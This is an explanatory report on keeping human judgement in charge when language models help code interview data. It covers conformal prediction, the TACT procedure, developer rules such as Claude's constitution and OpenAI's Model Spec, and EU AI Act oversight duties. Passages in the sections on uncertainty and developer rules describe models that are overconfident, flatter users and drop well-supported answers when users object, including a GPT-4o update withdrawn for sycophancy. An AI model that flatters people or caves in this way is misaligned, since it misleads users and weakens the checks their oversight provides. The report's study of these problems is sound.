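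Checking a quotation would not help the researcher decide between "cost" and "distrust" for the price remark. A more useful output would include the model's assumption that the study classifies complaints by topic and not by the feeling behind them. The researcher could then reject that assumption for every excerpt at once.

### Stated uncertainty and lists of possible answers

Expressions of uncertainty in a model's replies could also protect the researcher's judgement. But according to Moghaddam and Alipour, language models rarely include them unprompted, and tend to be strongly overconfident when prompted to express their confidence. People then rely on them too much and make more mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of expressed uncertainty on 404 people answering medical questions. Participants agreed with the AI less often, and answered more accurately, when its replies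 included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

*Conformal prediction* replaces such phrases with a list of possible answers and a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Suppose the model has to identify which of eight medicines each patient is talking about, and pharmacy records give the answer for 99 interviews. The researcher notes the probability that the model gave to the right medicine in each of these interviews and ranks the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 15%, then for each new interview the model lists every medicine to which it gives at least 15%. If the new interview is of the same kind, the right medicine's probability is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it ranks in the first 90, which puts the right medicine on the list.

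The guarantee holds only on average. If four in five patients speak plainly and the rest hint, the list could meet the 90% target while containing the right answer for 95% of those who speak plainly and only 70% of those who hint. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that stricter guarantees require longer lists, while better models can meet the same guarantee with shorter ones.

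When an AI system offers a list of possible answers, a person still has to choose from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users, an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list and someone who picks at random. If every list has three medicines and 90% of lists include the right one, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%.

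Experiments with people show that conformal lists help in some conditions. In a randomised trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared conformal lists with the model's top answers as aids for people labelling images. The conformal lists gave no advantage on easy images but helped somewhat on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the lists were short. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) still consider it unclear how useful these lists are for human decisions, because the guarantee doesn't neatly match people's goals or how they use a list.

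The price remark has no answer key, so no such guarantee is possible. The model could still show "cost" and "distrust" side by side. That might keep the researcher from settling on "cost" too early, but it could also make him think these were the only reasonable options.

### TACT and the blind sample

*TACT* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for survey answers and similar texts that combines several of these protections. In the interview study it would work as follows.

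1. A program draws two separate random samples of 100 excerpts, which the researchers will code without seeing any model output.
2. Three models from different companies each read all 1,000 excerpts and propose codes with supporting quotations. A program confirms that every quotation appears word for word in the transcripts.
3. Another model instance merges overlapping codes and records its reasons. A program sets aside any code that fewer than three patients support.
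4. At least two researchers write their own codes for the first sample. Only then do they compare these with the models' list, which they edit and approve.
5. Three models independently apply the approved codes to every excerpt, and a code stands if at least two of them assign it.
6. The researchers apply the approved codes to the second sample and compare the results with the models' coding.

The word-for-word check does not rely on a model being careful. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that separate checks also worked more reliably than cautionary instructions when language models judged another program's claims about computer code.

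"Distrust" is most likely to survive in step 4. If 30 of the 1,000 excerpts express distrust, the first sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 65% with 10 such excerpts and to 41% with five. A researcher must also recognise the distrust when reading the excerpt.

Before that, the merging model might fold "distrust" into "cost" because many of the same excerpts support both. The researchers could see the merge in the model's record, and would be more likely to object if they had just written "distrust" themselves. If they approved a list without "distrust", the later steps might not reveal the gap, because the models can mark an excerpt as uncovered when no code fits, but "cost" fits the price remark.

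The models' vote could still remove an approved "distrust" code from some excerpts. If one model applied "distrust" to a remark because of the missing explanation, but the other two applied only "cost" because of the price, the remark would count as "cost" alone. When the models agree too little on a code, it goes back to the researchers, who can redefine it, drop it, or keep it and give a reason. When Choudhuri and colleagues tried the procedure, 34 of the first 80 codes fell below their threshold. A code that depends on hints would probably fall below it too, and the researcher would have to be willing to defend it.

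That trial used 256 online discussions about the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Another team had labelled the discussions by hand in 2023, and Choudhuri and colleagues measured agreement with those labels on a scale where 1 is perfect. TACT scored 0.71, or 0.72 in a fuller version in which additional models criticised each step, while a single model doing the whole analysis scored 0.65. TACT cost $35 to $86 in model use.

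The trial gives no evidence that the blind sample contributed to this. Choudhuri and colleagues did not run the procedure without it, and the two researchers who coded 50 discussions blind found no code that the models had missed. The blind sample was also unlikely to reveal missed codes in this data, because the 2023 team had recorded only what people stated explicitly. In an earlier project, *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), two researchers reviewed the models' themes alongside the supporting survey answers, but the paper describes no blind sample. The two projects used different data, so comparing them can't show what the blind sample adds. A proper test would randomly assign teams to review the same list of codes with or without a blind sample, and count the missing codes each team found.

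Choudhuri and colleagues also advise that TACT may add little if two researchers could code the material within a week. At three minutes per excerpt, two people could split the interview study's 1,000 excerpts and finish in 25 hours each, so the study may not need TACT.

### A codebook in which people decided every category

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to classify what American schoolteachers ask of an AI platform, but they had about 45,000 messages, far too many to code by hand. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, a large language model suggested labels, and people decided what became a category.

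The researchers began with 256 exchanges, most consisting of a teacher's request, the AI's reply and the teacher's next message. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled these exchanges, and two researchers reviewed all the labels and grouped them by hand. The model then labelled 9,352 more exchanges. The researchers reviewed 1,000 of these outputs and decided which labels to merge. For example, they combined "create quiz" with "generate formative assessment" but kept "inquiry-based learning" separate from "project-based learning".

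Next, Claude 3.5 Haiku applied the draft list to another 11,539 exchanges. It could choose "Other" if nothing fitted, and the researchers read every case where it did. This produced a list of 67 codes. Finally, three trained people used the list to code 2,560 new messages and found they needed five more codes.

One of the five was "Culturally Responsive Teaching", which the earlier list would have included under a broader code for adapting lessons to different students. Distrust could be coded as "cost" in the same way. The model would have no reason to choose "Other" for the price remark, so people would probably notice the missing code only if they read new excerpts themselves. But they would have the list in front of them, which could make them less likely to think of "distrust" than TACT's researchers, who code before they see the models' list.

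The five additions show that people can find gaps after a model has processed much more material than they have, but not that the models were incapable of finding them. The new messages came from a later period, and Liu and colleagues report that some of the added codes reflect uses that had grown since the earlier one. The models were also old by 2026. The team did not test simpler arrangements, such as having people develop the codes from a small sample alone or asking a newer model to read the same new messages.

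Human coders can also become too dependent on one another. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), five models and the three human coders applied the final 72 codes to the same messages. An outside expert then compared 855 pairs of coded messages without knowing who or what had coded them. The human coders agreed with one another much more than with the models. But when the expert had a preference between a person's coding and a model's, the expert chose the person's 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. For several codes, the expert rejected the human coders' shared interpretation. The coders had discussed difficult cases together during training, which may have given them the same habits.

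One expert's preferences don't establish the right answer either, but the researcher could easily borrow the method. He could give a colleague the transcript with "cost" and "distrust" as two suggested labels, without saying which was his and which was the model's, so that she could not defer to either of them.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also try to influence how their models treat users' judgement. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, released in January 2026 and used in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It allows reliance that a person would "endorse on reflection", such as asking for code they don't want to learn to write, but says Claude should take into account a person's wish to improve their own skills. It also says Claude should avoid flattery, encourage independent thinking, and raise concerns about a request before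 respecting the user's decision.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant should not agree with everything, may push back politely when a request runs counter to the user's interests, and must not steer users towards its own agenda. An October 2025 version added a section that discourages emotional reliance. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command, from OpenAI to developers to users, partly because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

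The two companies therefore agree on much of what a model should do if the researcher tells it to code every remark about price as "cost". The model may point out that some patients seem to be complaining about the lack of an explanation, and should then normally follow his instruction. The companies differ more on reliance. Anthropic's test covers both intellectual and emotional dependence, but it is hard to apply because a busy researcher might sincerely endorse letting the model choose all his codes, while the readers of his study would not. Neither document requires the model to withhold its label until he has recorded his own, so he would have to ask for that.

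Published rules are poor evidence of how models behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its document. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, two months after publishing a Model Spec that warned against this. OpenAI has released some of its test prompts, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, so outsiders can run their own checks. The sycophancy experiments described earlier, which give indirect evidence on disagreement, found large differences between models.

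A model could endorse its rules and still give way when a user objects. *Claude's Constitution*, a third-party page, reproduces results from Anthropic in which Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the constitution in 48% of responses and Haiku 4.5 in 16%. Researchers would learn more by giving a model a well-supported label, having users object without offering a reason, and counting how often it changed its answer than by asking whether it supports its rules.

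### Article 14 and the named overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and stop the system. The design must also help these people remain aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties would probably not cover a researcher coding interviews with an ordinary chatbot, but they would usually cover a hospital using AI to read scans.

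Awareness of the risk of over-reliance may not be enough to protect people's judgement, since even the doctors trained to use AI in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice than with good advice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require providers to have overseers record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, or to show by experiment that overseers catch the system's errors.

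A named overseer can also become a convenient person to blame. Elish (2019) calls this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little real control may take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers instead. The Act offers some protection against this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. But even a doctor with full authority to reject an AI's diagnosis can't exercise that authority well if she has only two minutes per scan.

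*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green proposes requiring institutions to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. A hospital, for example, would have to plant known errors among its AI's readings and measure how many its doctors caught in the time they normally have. Only then could it hold any of them responsible for errors in the other readings.
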